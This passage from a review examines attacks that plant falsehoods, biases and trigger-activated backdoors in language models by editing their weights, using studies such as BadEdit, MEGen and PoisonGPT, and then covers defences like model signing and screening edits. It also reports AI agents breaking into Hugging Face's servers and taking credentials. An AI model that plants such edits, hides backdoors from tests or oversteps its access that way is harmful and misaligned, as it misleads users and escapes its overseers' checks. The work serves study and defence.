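| Alpaca-7b | 45 / 53 | 78 / 68 | 94 / 96 |
| Vicuna-7b | 75 / 80 | 71 / 60 | 97 / 99 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common-sense falsehoods are easier to plant than specialist ones. The efficacy scores support this only weakly, because specialist falsehoods scored higher in six of the 15 combinations, and with 100 claims in each set, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The portability scores are stronger evidence, since common-sense falsehoods scored higher in all 15.

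However, portability is narrower here than usual. It measures only whether the model still gives the false answer when the question uses another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for vaccines. Some of the specialist names are poor substitutes, so part of the gap may come from the questions. For instance, the question about tachyons uses "hypothetical particles", which also describes many other particles.

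The tests probably also make the attack look more effective than it would be in ordinary use. The models were told to answer with a short phrase and no further context, so they could not add that a claim was false or disputed. Some of the paraphrased questions ask only what people claim. For example, "microchips" is a reasonable answer to "What is claimed to be contained in vaccines?" Questions like this may be why the unedited Llama3-8b gave the target answer to 10% of the paraphrases.

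In-context editing had the highest efficacy in every model except Llama3-8b, where both kinds of write did better on common-sense falsehoods. Llama3-8b's safety training may have made it resist well-known falsehoods in a prompt, which a write would avoid because the claim is no longer in the prompt. In-context editing did better than ROME on specialist falsehoods, which fits this explanation because the model is less likely to recognise those claims as false. But the evidence is weak because it comes from only one model.

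### What one biased sentence does

BBQ is a set of questions that test language models for social bias. Some are ambiguous, and the correct answer to these is "unknown". One describes a girl and a boy who are new in a maths class and asks for the gender of the one who performs poorly. Chen and colleagues edited models to give the stereotyped answer instead of "unknown". After ROME edits, Llama3-8b gave the stereotyped answer to 92% of the gender questions, up from 44%, and to all of the race questions, up from 14.8%. On rephrased questions, the rates rose from 52% to 72% for gender and from 29.6% to 92.6% for race.

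ROME reached at least 88% on gender and 81% on race in all five models. Its edits carried over less reliably to rephrased gender questions, to which Vicuna-7b and the older Mistral gave the stereotyped answer only 24% of the time.

These percentages are based on 25 sentences about gender and 27 about race, so one changed answer moves a score by about four points. The scores are also noisy. For the older Mistral, the paper reports 12% on the rephrased gender questions before the ROME edits and 0% before fine-tuning, although both figures describe the same unedited model and Chen and colleagues had switched off random sampling. The difference is three answers, which GPT-4 may have judged differently on different occasions.

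Planting one biased sentence in a model can also increase its bias about groups the sentence does not mention. Chen and colleagues planted single biased sentences in Llama3-8b, five for each of gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability. After each edit, they measured how often the model gave a definite answer to ambiguous questions about all five categories. On average, a ROME edit with one gender stereotype raised this rate for race, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender.

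In one example, the planted sentence was a claim that secretaries are women. A test question described an African American person and a Roma person in a shop when the police arrived, and asked for the race of the clothing thief. The unedited model answered "Unknown", but the edited model answered "Black". Fine-tuning also raised the rates of biased answers, while in-context editing had much less effect.

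The effect depended heavily on which sentence the researchers planted. Across the five gender-stereotype sentences, the standard deviation of the race score was 11.6 percentage points with ROME and 21.8 with fine-tuning.

It is also unclear whether prejudice spread from one group to another. The bias score counts every definite answer as biased, even one that goes against a stereotype. Each edit replaced "unknown" with a definite answer, so it may have made the model guess when it used to decline. This would raise the score for every group, even if the model had learned no new stereotype about most of them. A control edit that replaced "unknown" with a harmless definite answer would help distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, a model that names a thief's race without evidence can do harm.

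Chen and colleagues called the effect on fairness "catastrophic" in the abstract of their 2024 version. In the version the AAAI conference published in March 2026, they say only that one biased sentence can degrade a model's overall fairness.

### Whether ordinary tests reveal the attack

To find out whether users would notice, Chen and colleagues tested Llama3-8b after single edits on four benchmarks: BoolQ (without the accompanying passages), Natural Questions, GSM8K (school maths problems) and NLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another). For comparison, they also made edits that corrected the model's mistakes. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five ROME edits of each kind.

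| Edit | BoolQ | Natural Questions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.40 | 35.81 | 99.60 | 85.00 |
| False fact | 61.12 | 35.24 | 99.56 | 84.96 |
| Biased sentence | 61.96 | 35.88 | 99.56 | 85.36 |
| Correction | 59.92 | 35.88 | 99.44 | 84.80 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacks are highly stealthy. They do not state how many questions each test contained, but the scores for BoolQ, GSM8K and NLI are all consistent with 500 (for example, 62.40% is 312 out of 500). If BoolQ had 500 questions, its drop from 62.40% to 61.12% is about six questions.

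An accuracy of 62% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about four points. Asking the same questions before and after an edit removes much of this error from the comparison, but each average covers only five edits, whose BoolQ scores typically differed by about a point. The table therefore rules out large damage but not a loss of a point or two. BoolQ scores also had little room to fall, because the model started at only 62.40%. Guessing would score 50%, and always giving the more common answer would score higher.

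The GSM8K baseline is not credible. The problems take several steps to solve, and the model had to answer in numerals without additional context. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is very unlikely to have got 498 out of 500 right under those conditions. The scoring rule may have accepted any number as correct, in which case this column would not show whether the edits harmed the model's arithmetic.

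The other columns show that a single ROME edit did not do much general damage to Llama3-8b. But on GPT-J, the original ROME code could expose the attack by making the model collapse.

Tests of this kind were unlikely to expose a planted fact, because they consist of a few hundred questions on other subjects. They also can't show whether the editor meant harm, since the corrections lowered the BoolQ score more than the attacks did.

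### False medical facts

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, studied medicine, where a false answer could injure someone. They expect hospitals to favour open models, which can run on their own machines without sending patient data to a company. A hospital might download such a model from a shared repository, train it further and upload the result for others. Han and colleagues warn that someone with a financial interest, such as a drug company promoting its product, could tamper with a model shared this way.

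They used GPT-4o to write 1,025 test cases, each with a true and a false completion of a biomedical statement. Rephrasings and questions from other contexts brought the total to 5,125 prompts. A doctor with 12 years of experience checked 50 of the cases and found 47 consistent with the intended false statement, two almost consistent and one inconsistent. The models were GPT-J, Llama-2-7B, Llama3-8b and Meditron-7B, a medical model built on Llama 2.

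The attack uses the same rank-one formula as ROME. The paper's printed version computes C from the new key alone, but that matrix has no inverse, so the researchers presumably used ROME's usual estimate from many keys.

Han and colleagues describe the attack as changing 1.1% of the model's weights, which matches the size of one feed-forward matrix in GPT-J (about 67 million of 6 billion weights).

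After the attack, the false completions became much more probable and the true ones less probable, on both the original prompts and paraphrases. Perplexity did not change. The rank-one writes were also better than fine-tuning at producing the false answer, extending it to paraphrases and related questions, and leaving unrelated facts intact.

The falsehoods also appeared in longer answers. The drug nitroprusside lowers blood pressure, but after an edit planted the claim that it treats high blood sugar, GPT-J repeated that claim in several contexts. Across the test cases, the generated text became more similar to the planted statements, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴¹. This rules out chance but does not show that the effect was large.

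Han and colleagues conclude that the models fully absorbed the false facts and could reason with them, but their evidence does not fully support this. They measured similarity with a second language model that compares the meanings of two texts, and a model that just kept repeating the false object would also score higher. For example, after an edit that made a model store aspirin as a cancer treatment, the model used words such as "gene", "cell" and "chemotherapy" more often. It may have been reasoning from the new fact, or this may have been the "loud facts" problem, in which an edited object intrudes wherever its subject appears.

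They also tested Llama3-8b on questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They wrote 1,048 false statements related to these questions into the model's parameters, and the edited model answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the original. This figure counts all changed answers, which aren't necessarily wrong. If a single copy of the model carried all 1,048 edits, some of the changes could come from accumulated damage rather than the falsehoods themselves.

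In another test, the false facts persisted to the end of a conversation that had moved on to unrelated questions, which is expected because the edit changed the model's weights.

Weight edits are only one way to corrupt a medical model. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes work by Alber and colleagues on poisoning the data used to train such models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers attacks through malicious prompts and fine-tuning. Writes to the weights can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, as Han and colleagues found in Llama3-8b.

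### How firmly a model holds a planted fact

A model that gives a false answer to a direct question may drop it when a user objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how closely planted facts behave like those a model learned in its original training. They want to control what models believe to make AI safer, but their results also bear on how useful an edit is to an attacker.

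They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model about ten times the size of those in the attack studies. Some were plausible, such as an invented recent news event. Others contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true.

The researchers compared three ways of planting these facts: a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written by another model; editing with AlphaEdit; and synthetic document fine-tuning. For the third, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that treated the falsehood as true. The researchers then trained the target model on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

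Some tests checked whether the model applied a false fact when it wasn't asked about the fact directly. For the false fact that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Other tests challenged the false fact. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the falsehood. They also had a second model argue against the falsehood over four turns of debate.

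AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often planting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. The prompted model used the false facts in its work but often abandoned them when challenged. The facts taught through synthetic documents usually held up in both kinds of test, though the most blatant falsehoods were fragile. In the debates, the model trained on these documents sometimes tried to convince its opponent by citing details from them.

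A planted fact could affect a model's answers in one situation but not in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but correctly labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Longer reasoning also did almost nothing to make a model reject the false facts, although Slocum and colleagues tested this only for facts planted with synthetic documents. They planted six in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it look for contradictions while reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens. In one answer, the model recalled that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

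The edits may have done worse because a model estimating a bakery's budget can retrieve the fact without using the edited key. Training on documents exposes the model to the false fact in many contexts. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them more varied, the facts carried over much better to indirect questions. Answers to direct questions hardly improved, so a test of efficacy alone would have missed the benefit.

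Whether an edit is shallow seems to depend more on its training data than on its rank. Slocum and colleagues also trained on the documents using rank-one updates. One pass gave weak results, but ten passes planted the facts firmly.

The comparison is limited because AlphaEdit is designed for facts with a short subject and object. The researchers had to break each story into single-sentence facts, many of which still had long, awkward subjects. Using more rewordings of each sentence did not help. The results are good evidence that AlphaEdit cannot plant a detailed story, but weaker evidence about whether it can plant a simple fact, such as a country's capital.

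An attacker can therefore choose between a quick edit and training on synthetic documents, which plants a more durable falsehood. A ROME edit takes seconds on a small model. Generating synthetic documents for one fact cost about $80 with the model that Slocum and colleagues mostly used, not counting training. Document training can also make the falsehood conspicuous. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone mentioned the planted fact in answers to distantly related questions, and mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this but didn't eliminate it. A quick, shallow edit may be enough for many attacks, because a user who accepts the first answer never challenges it.

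### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or phrase. Tests that don't include the trigger don't detect it, because the model otherwise behaves normally. A write can create a backdoor if it targets the trigger's key and ordinary text produces keys that overlap very little with that key.

A backdoor is harder to write than a fact, because the trigger has to work in many different sentences and its key varies between them. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted model editing to plant backdoors and tested it on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They wanted the model to produce a chosen output whenever the trigger appeared, such as labelling any film review negative. The attack used 15 examples and took two minutes on GPT-2 XL and just over six on GPT-J.

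The table below shows how often, in percent, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen output. The last column gives the rate after the altered model was trained further on clean data. The clean data was the task's full training set for film reviews and news topics, and a general set of instructions for the other two tests.

| Test and model | Before the write | After the write | After further training |
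|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 XL | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | 0.0 | 100.0 | 89.3 |
| News topics, GPT-2 XL | 0.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| News topics, GPT-J | 0.0 | 100.0 | 85.1 |
| Factual statements, GPT-2 XL | 0.1 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Factual statements, GPT-J | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Tone of replies, GPT-2 XL | 5.4 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| Tone of replies, GPT-J | 6.7 | 96.9 | 84.4 |

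Without the trigger, the models performed almost exactly as before. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL classified 86.12% of film reviews correctly before the write and 86.08% afterwards. On CoQA, an unrelated question-answering test, its score fell from 44.5% to 44.3%.

Li and colleagues also report that their backdoors survive further training much better than those of older methods. In GPT-J, the film-review backdoor from a standard older attack stopped working completely after further training. But this comparison limited the older methods to the same 15 examples, far fewer than they normally use. With the full training set of 67,349 examples, the older methods also had initial success rates above 98%, though they took hours and reduced performance on unrelated tasks more.

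Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEGen*, tested a less obvious kind of backdoor on Llama-2-7b-chat and Baichuan2-7b-chat. When the trigger is present, the model still carries out the user's request but includes harmful content in its answer. In one example, it summarised an article about a former baseball player and then called him a dangerous individual who should be arrested. The triggers are ordinary words that fit the wording of the request, so they are less noticeable than rare or meaningless words.

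In Llama-2-7b-chat, the trigger worked at least 99.8% of the time on film reviews and between 91.6% and 98% of the time on news summaries. It was less reliable on other tasks. On factual questions, success fell from about 94% to 63% when the attack used 30 examples instead of 20. When the model had to find names in a text, the trigger worked almost every time for places and organisations but almost never for people.

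Qiu and colleagues counted successes generously. They searched the outputs for keywords, had GPT-4 look for harmful content in outputs without a match, and then checked the remaining failures by hand. Because they rechecked only failures, the later steps could raise the success rate but not lower it.

The harmful content appeared in at most 1.4% of answers to requests without the trigger. This figure doesn't measure how often users would set off the backdoor by accident, which matters more when the trigger is an ordinary word.

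The write to Baichuan2 lowered its accuracy on film reviews without the trigger from 89.90% to 70.75%, a drop that a user comparing it with the original model would probably notice. When Qiu and colleagues trained the altered model further on clean film reviews, its accuracy rose to 96.55%, matching an unaltered copy with the same training, but the trigger still worked 96.33% of the time.

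## How an altered model reaches users, and how its origin can be checked

ROME adds no weights, so an edited model file has the same size and format as the original, and the model runs at the same speed.

An open model usually passes through several parties before it reaches a user, such as a hospital that wants to run it on its own machines. A developer trains the model and stores its weights in files, which an employee with access could edit before release. The developer then uploads the files to a model hub (a website where people share models), such as Hugging Face or NVIDIA's NGC Catalog. An intruder or a dishonest employee at the hub could replace the files.

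Other people download the model, train it further on medical text or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and upload the result under their own names. Any of them could add an edit, which would then be passed on to everyone who builds on that copy. Someone could also upload an altered copy under a name that resembles the developer's. Once the hospital has its copy, anyone who can write to the disk where it is stored can change the weights before the software loads them.

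### The PoisonGPT demonstration

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security, a company then developing a product for tracing the origin of models, describe using ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in the name of the real developer, EleutherAI. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its account. Huynh and Hardouin imagined a school that downloads the edited model for a history chatbot and passes the false answer on to its students.

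They then ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that a hub could hardly detect such edits by testing uploads. But ToxiGen is unlikely to reveal a false fact about the moon landing, and they report no other benchmark, so their claim that the model stayed accurate on everything else goes beyond their evidence. The edit did avoid the collapse that the original ROME code can cause in GPT-J, probably because its key came from the word "moon", well after the start of the prompt.

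Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly announced that the model was malicious, so the case doesn't show that the hub could have found the edit on its own. By then people had downloaded the model more than 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The page carried a warning that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the planted falsehood. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and that hardly anyone would have left out the "h" in "EleutherAI" by accident. The demonstration shows that making and uploading an altered model is easy, but not that such a model would fool many people.

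A spokeswoman for Hugging Face said that its content policy forbids intentionally deceptive uploads, and that Mithril's framing advertised its own product. She also agreed that current methods of examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour.

### The case for treating editing as a serious risk

*Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that language models are easy to edit and that the edits are hard to notice, as PoisonGPT illustrates. Free libraries such as EasyEdit let people with little programming experience edit a model, usually with only one example per fact. Writing ten facts into LLaMA-7B takes almost 170 seconds with MEMIT and less than seven with MEND, not counting the time needed to train MEND's networks. The edits are hard to notice because they mostly leave unrelated facts unchanged.

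Model hubs let anyone upload a modified model and don't check how it was modified. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a model offered as an improved summariser of news articles. The publisher may have trained it on news, making it better at summarising, and then added a few political falsehoods. A user who compares its weights with the original model's learns little, because the news training also changed the weights.

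People who notice a false answer may also not suspect an attack, because language models often make factual mistakes and a planted one looks like any other.

One of the three objections the paper answers is that editing can ruin a model, as the collapse studies found. Youssef and colleagues reply that small corrections to the code fix this. They are too optimistic in adding that methods other than ROME and its relatives seem free of such side effects, because MEND also destroyed Llama2-7b within 107 edits, though an attacker may need only one edit.

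Youssef and colleagues argue that edited models pose a risk even though most people use commercial services such as ChatGPT, whose developers control the weights. Journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves, and employees of the commercial developers could make an edit from inside. Youssef and colleagues also argue that edits matter even though unedited models already produce bias and misinformation, because many detection methods look for systematic patterns, which a single targeted edit may not produce.

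The researchers also rate how vulnerable different groups are. Companies that build or fine-tune models rank low, people who run downloaded models rank in the middle, and people who read text from these models without knowing its source rank highest. The researchers rate an attack as highly likely for every group, though the record so far offers little support for this. Both the vulnerability and likelihood ratings are their own judgements.

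### Malicious uploads and a break-in

There seems to be no documented case of someone using a knowledge edit to mislead real users. PoisonGPT comes closest, and its makers disclosed it themselves.

Other malicious uploads do reach users. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a repository that posed as OpenAI's and delivered a data-stealing program. According to the headline, the program reached 244,000 users, but CipherWatch is a little-known security site, so the figure may be unreliable. Scanning the uploaded files did not reveal the harmful code because the repository fetched it from elsewhere when it ran. Hugging Face removed the repository after a report from HiddenLayer, a security company.

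The attack used malware, not false knowledge, but it suggests that a false name can attract far more people than PoisonGPT did. It also suggests that there may be no reports of a malicious edit because a wrong answer about a drug or a politician gives investigators nothing to trace, unlike stolen passwords or suspicious network traffic.

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one production machine and obtained production credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

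*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the company later found no unauthorized change to its code and no database write from the machines it examined, but cautions that these findings do not rule out the intruders having had write access. Hugging Face's statement about tampering covers public models. Finding no evidence of a change gives less assurance than comparing every hosted file with a signed original.

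### From one model to another

A planted fact can also reach people who never use the altered model, if other models repeat it. *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a chat room in which one altered copy of a model and four unedited copies discussed a given fact for three rounds. The platform gave every copy harmless instructions, so the attacker could not just tell a model to lie.

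To make the altered copy more persuasive, the researchers first had it answer each question both briefly and at length with supporting evidence, and trained it to prefer the long answers. They then used ROME to plant a false fact, drawn from 1,000 in CounterFact and 1,000 in zsRE. For comparison, they also planted the facts by fine-tuning one layer, without the persuasion training. The table shows how often, in percent, the unedited copies gave the false answer after the discussion.

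| Model and dataset | Fine-tuning | ROME only | ROME with persuasion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, CounterFact | 5.2 | 23.1 | 42.3 |
| Vicuna 7B, zsRE | 9.1 | 29.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 19.5 | 36.0 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, zsRE | 11.0 | 18.6 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 7B, CounterFact | 15.2 | 47.3 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 7B, zsRE | 4.1 | 37.3 | 40.3 |

When asked on their own, unedited models gave these false answers at most 5.2% of the time. The persuasion training made a large difference only in Vicuna. Falsehoods that GPT-4 had rewritten to be offensive spread less, at rates of 9.8% to 18.0% with the full attack.

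The unedited copies may also have influenced the altered one. Vicuna's altered copy gave the false answer to 98.6% of the CounterFact questions when alone but to only 62.7% in the group. In Llama 3, the figure barely changed. The false answer also spread less in larger groups of Vicuna copies, from 45.8% of cases with one unedited copy to 28.8% with nine.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the edit explains only part of the spread. Ju and colleagues put the false CounterFact answers into the prompts of unedited models, without any supporting evidence. Vicuna gave the false answer 47.7% of the time, Llama 3 75.7% and Gemma 96.0%. These models readily repeat false claims in their prompts, so any participant that stated the falsehood might have had a similar effect. When the platform controls the prompts, the attacker needs the edit to make a participant state the falsehood.

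The discussion doesn't change the unedited copies' weights, so its effect should end once the conversation is no longer in their context. To test a longer-lasting route, the researchers stored the conversations in a searchable database and let unedited models retrieve passages from it later. With ten passages per question, the models gave the false CounterFact answer in 40% to 51% of cases.

Ju and colleagues also report that the attack left scores on the MMLU knowledge test almost unchanged. This is informative for Vicuna and Llama 3, but Gemma scored only 13.7% before any edit. Guessing among the test's four options would give 25%, so something was probably wrong with how they ran or scored the test on Gemma.

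The simulation favoured the attacker because the models had to discuss the very fact the attacker had planted and could not look it up. The researchers suggest two defences, a separate "guardian" agent with fact-checking tools and prompts that tell models to question what others say.

### Checksums and signatures

The simplest way to check that nobody has replaced a file is a checksum, or hash, which is a short string computed from the whole file. With a modern cryptographic hash, changing one bit of one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the hash of the hospital's download matches the one the developer published, the hospital has the developer's file.

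The weakness is in how the hospital learns the right hash, because someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash displayed beside it. A digital signature solves this by connecting the hash to an identity. The developer uses a secret key to compute the signature. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature.

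A model consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signature for the whole collection. The publisher's software computes a hash for each file, splitting very large files into parts, and lists the hashes in a manifest. It puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same list always produces the same bytes, and signs it. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own format doesn't have to change.

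The user's software first checks that the signature is valid and comes from an identity the user trusts. It then reads the expected hashes from the manifest, compares them with hashes it computes from the files on disk, and rejects the model if any don't match. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends doing this right after the download and again just before loading the model. The second check would also catch a change made on the hospital's own disk.

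If a developer's secret key leaks, a thief could sign altered models in the developer's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by issuing certificates that expire quickly and are tied to an account. It also records each signing in a public log, where developers can look for signatures they did not make.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows which identity signed the files and that the files have not changed since. If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J and somebody had later replaced the weights in EleutherAI's own account, the signature check would have failed, because even one ROME edit changes the hash.

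The signature check might not have stopped PoisonGPT. Mithril could have signed its altered copy as "EleuterAI", and the signature would have been valid. A valid signature from a stranger is little reason to trust a model, so the check would protect a school only if the school's software accepted only EleutherAI's identity, or if somebody read the name carefully.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. A signature made after the alteration would be valid for the altered weights, so checking it would not reveal the change.

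The guide also claims that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. This is true if users check the signature themselves and the hub has no control over the publisher's identity. The claim is less clearly true for a prototype on Google's hub Kaggle. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Case Study* (2025) describes how the hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's hub account as the identity. Someone who took over the hub could presumably sign an altered model the same way, though the public log would record it.

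A signature does not show that a model's answers are true. A developer can edit a model to output the claim that Gagarin walked on the moon, then sign it, and the signature check will succeed for every user. The guide acknowledges that signing also does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and recommends testing as well.

### Records of how a model was made

A build record, or provenance record, is a signed statement that a certain process produced the model from certain inputs, such as an original model, a dataset and a training program. Anyone who trains the model further can add a record that refers to the previous one. If a copy turns out to contain a falsehood, investigators can follow these records back to find out who handled it.

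The signature shows who made the statement, but the statement can still be false. The publisher of the news summariser could truthfully list the original model and the news articles but leave out the edit. To catch the omission, somebody would have to repeat the training and compare the results. Huynh and Hardouin consider this practically impossible, because small random differences in hardware and software lead to different weights, and retraining a large model costs too much.

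Mithril proposed AICert, a tool with which the computer training a model would use secure hardware to produce cryptographic proof of the data and code used. Users would then not have to take the publisher's word for how the model was made. Even a genuine proof cannot show that the training data was true. An attacker who plants a falsehood through synthetic documents, as in the study by Slocum and colleagues, could present an accurate record of every step, and users would have to notice for themselves that the documents were false.

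The guide by the Coalition for Secure AI proposes a more modest approach, in which users decide whose statements to believe and stop trusting anyone whose statement turns out to be false. This works best for well-known publishers with a reputation to lose, since an attacker who is caught can open a new account.

### Signing in practice

The common standard is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, which works with Sigstore as well as with ordinary keys. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF's case study lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the standard, but describes the work there as an experiment.

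It is unclear how many models on Hugging Face carry a signature in 2026, or how many users check one. OpenSSF writes that nothing on hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training. The Coalition for Secure AI presents NGC as the first major hub with verifiable models at scale and mentions Hugging Face only as an example of a distributor. As of September 2025, OpenSSF's software did not yet support build records, though support was planned for future releases.

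Youssef and colleagues would like hubs to go further and verify that a model results from the training its publisher describes. As a smaller step, they propose a voluntary badge for publishers who declare which facts they have edited and how. A badge could help honest publishers earn trust, but an attacker would not declare the edit.

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires measures against "model poisoning" in AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Youssef and colleagues contrast this with rules in California and China, which focus on the training process and its data where they address such risks at all. Such rules might not cover an edit made after training.

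## Checking a write before accepting it

A maintainer who keeps the original model can run the same test on it and the edited copy, then discard the edited copy if it does worse. Some tests take almost no extra computation because the edit has already produced the number to check. Yang and colleagues consider a full set of benchmarks too slow to be practical after every edit. It therefore makes sense to start with the quickest tests and stop at the first clear failure.

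### Numbers from the update itself

ROME computes the denominator of its formula before it changes any weight, so checking it takes no extra work. A value far below the usual one indicates the mismatched keys that make an update explode. The usual value depends on the model. Benz and colleagues expect about 10 in GPT-2 XL, but the denominator averages 2.63 for ordinary edits to Llama2-7b.

The norm of the update matrix is a more general test, because it needs only the weights before and after the edit. Gupta and colleagues divide the norm by the number of entries in the matrix. When they plotted 5,000 separate ROME edits to GPT-J, one group had much larger norms than the rest. In later runs of sequential edits, the model collapsed when a fact from that group was edited. Gupta and colleagues give no cut-off, so a maintainer has to set one, for example by making 100 trial edits to the same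 layer and rejecting any edit whose norm is more than ten times the trial median.

A normal norm does not prove that an edit is safe. Setting two weights of about 0.83 to zero was enough to ruin OLMo-1B.

### Entropy of generated text

The next test requires running the model. Gupta and colleagues generate ten texts, count the share pᵢ that each vocabulary token has in them, and compute the entropy

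H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which they then normalize for the size of the vocabulary. A model that repeats one token forever has an entropy of 0. One that uses 100 tokens equally often has an entropy of log 100, or about 4.6 before normalization.

Low entropy in a model's output is a good indicator that the model has collapsed into repeating itself. But a ruined model can also produce varied nonsense, which an entropy test would miss.

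### Perplexity on 50 sentences

Perplexity doesn't depend on what the model generates. To measure it, Yang and colleagues assembled 10,000 English sentences from books, news, Wikipedia and other web text, along with smaller sets of 1,000 and 50.

Researchers tested whether perplexity can stand in for benchmarks by using edits to produce 23 damaged versions each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b. They spread 20 of each model's versions as evenly as they could between its original perplexity and 1,000, and aimed for 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 with the other three. They allowed any editing method; for example, 18 constrained fine-tuning edits brought Llama2-7b to a perplexity of 97, and a single ROME edit brought it to 9,613.

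They then tested every version on three tasks, or six for Llama2-7b, and calculated the rank correlation between perplexity and each score. Higher perplexity went with lower scores, and all the correlations were statistically significant (p < 0.01). They used 1,000 sentences for this validation and 50 for screening, and report that the size of the set made a negligible difference. Screening single edits took about 43 days on one graphics card. If each run covered both datasets in full, that is roughly ten seconds per edit, including the edit itself.

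Because the 23 versions range from healthy to ruined, the correlation shows that perplexity detects large damage, but a small rise may still be harmful. Yang and colleagues intend the measure only for drastic changes. The correlations were weaker for Natural Questions and for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, because scores on both had already fallen to the level of guessing when perplexity was moderate. Llama2-7b would pass the team's cut-off of 1,000 after 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, which raised its perplexity only to 99.8 but nearly destroyed its score on Natural Questions.

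A limit on perplexity relative to the original model is stricter. None of the 1,000 ordinary ROME edits in the follow-up study raised GPT-J's perplexity by more than 4%, so all of them would have passed a limit of 10% above the original.

### Two edits that mislead a locality test

Yang and colleagues compared two edits to GPT-2 XL to show why a locality score cannot replace perplexity. One was the edit that made Microsoft the maker of Motion, and the other changed the headquarters of Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto. Higher is better for every measure in the table except perplexity.

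| Measure | Motion edit | Vanderbilt edit |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | 1 | 0 |
| Similarity to reference texts | 69.08 | 43.65 |
| Entropy of word sequences | 612.29 | 642.65 |
| Perplexity | 6,274.74 | 68.38 |
| PIQA (%) | 54.62 | 70.78 |

The Vanderbilt edit barely changed perplexity or the PIQA score, so it did no measurable general harm. A maintainer who relied on locality would have discarded this working model and kept the ruined one. The ruined model also scores better on similarity to reference texts, and the entropies are too close to help much in telling the models apart.

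Yang and colleagues blame the small number of questions in locality tests and their simple format, in which the model only has to complete a token. But the Vanderbilt score of 0 may still reveal a real fault, since it means the answer to an unrelated question changed. Losing one fact is very unlikely to noticeably change perplexity on general text. A maintainer therefore needs both tests, and many more locality prompts than are usually used for one edit.

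The prompts should include other facts about the edited subject, because edits often break these. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on GPT-J with the RippleEdits benchmark. On average, the model went from right to wrong on 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. Requiring every nearby fact to stay correct would rule out most such edits, so a maintainer has to decide in advance which facts matter.

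### Benchmarks and chance

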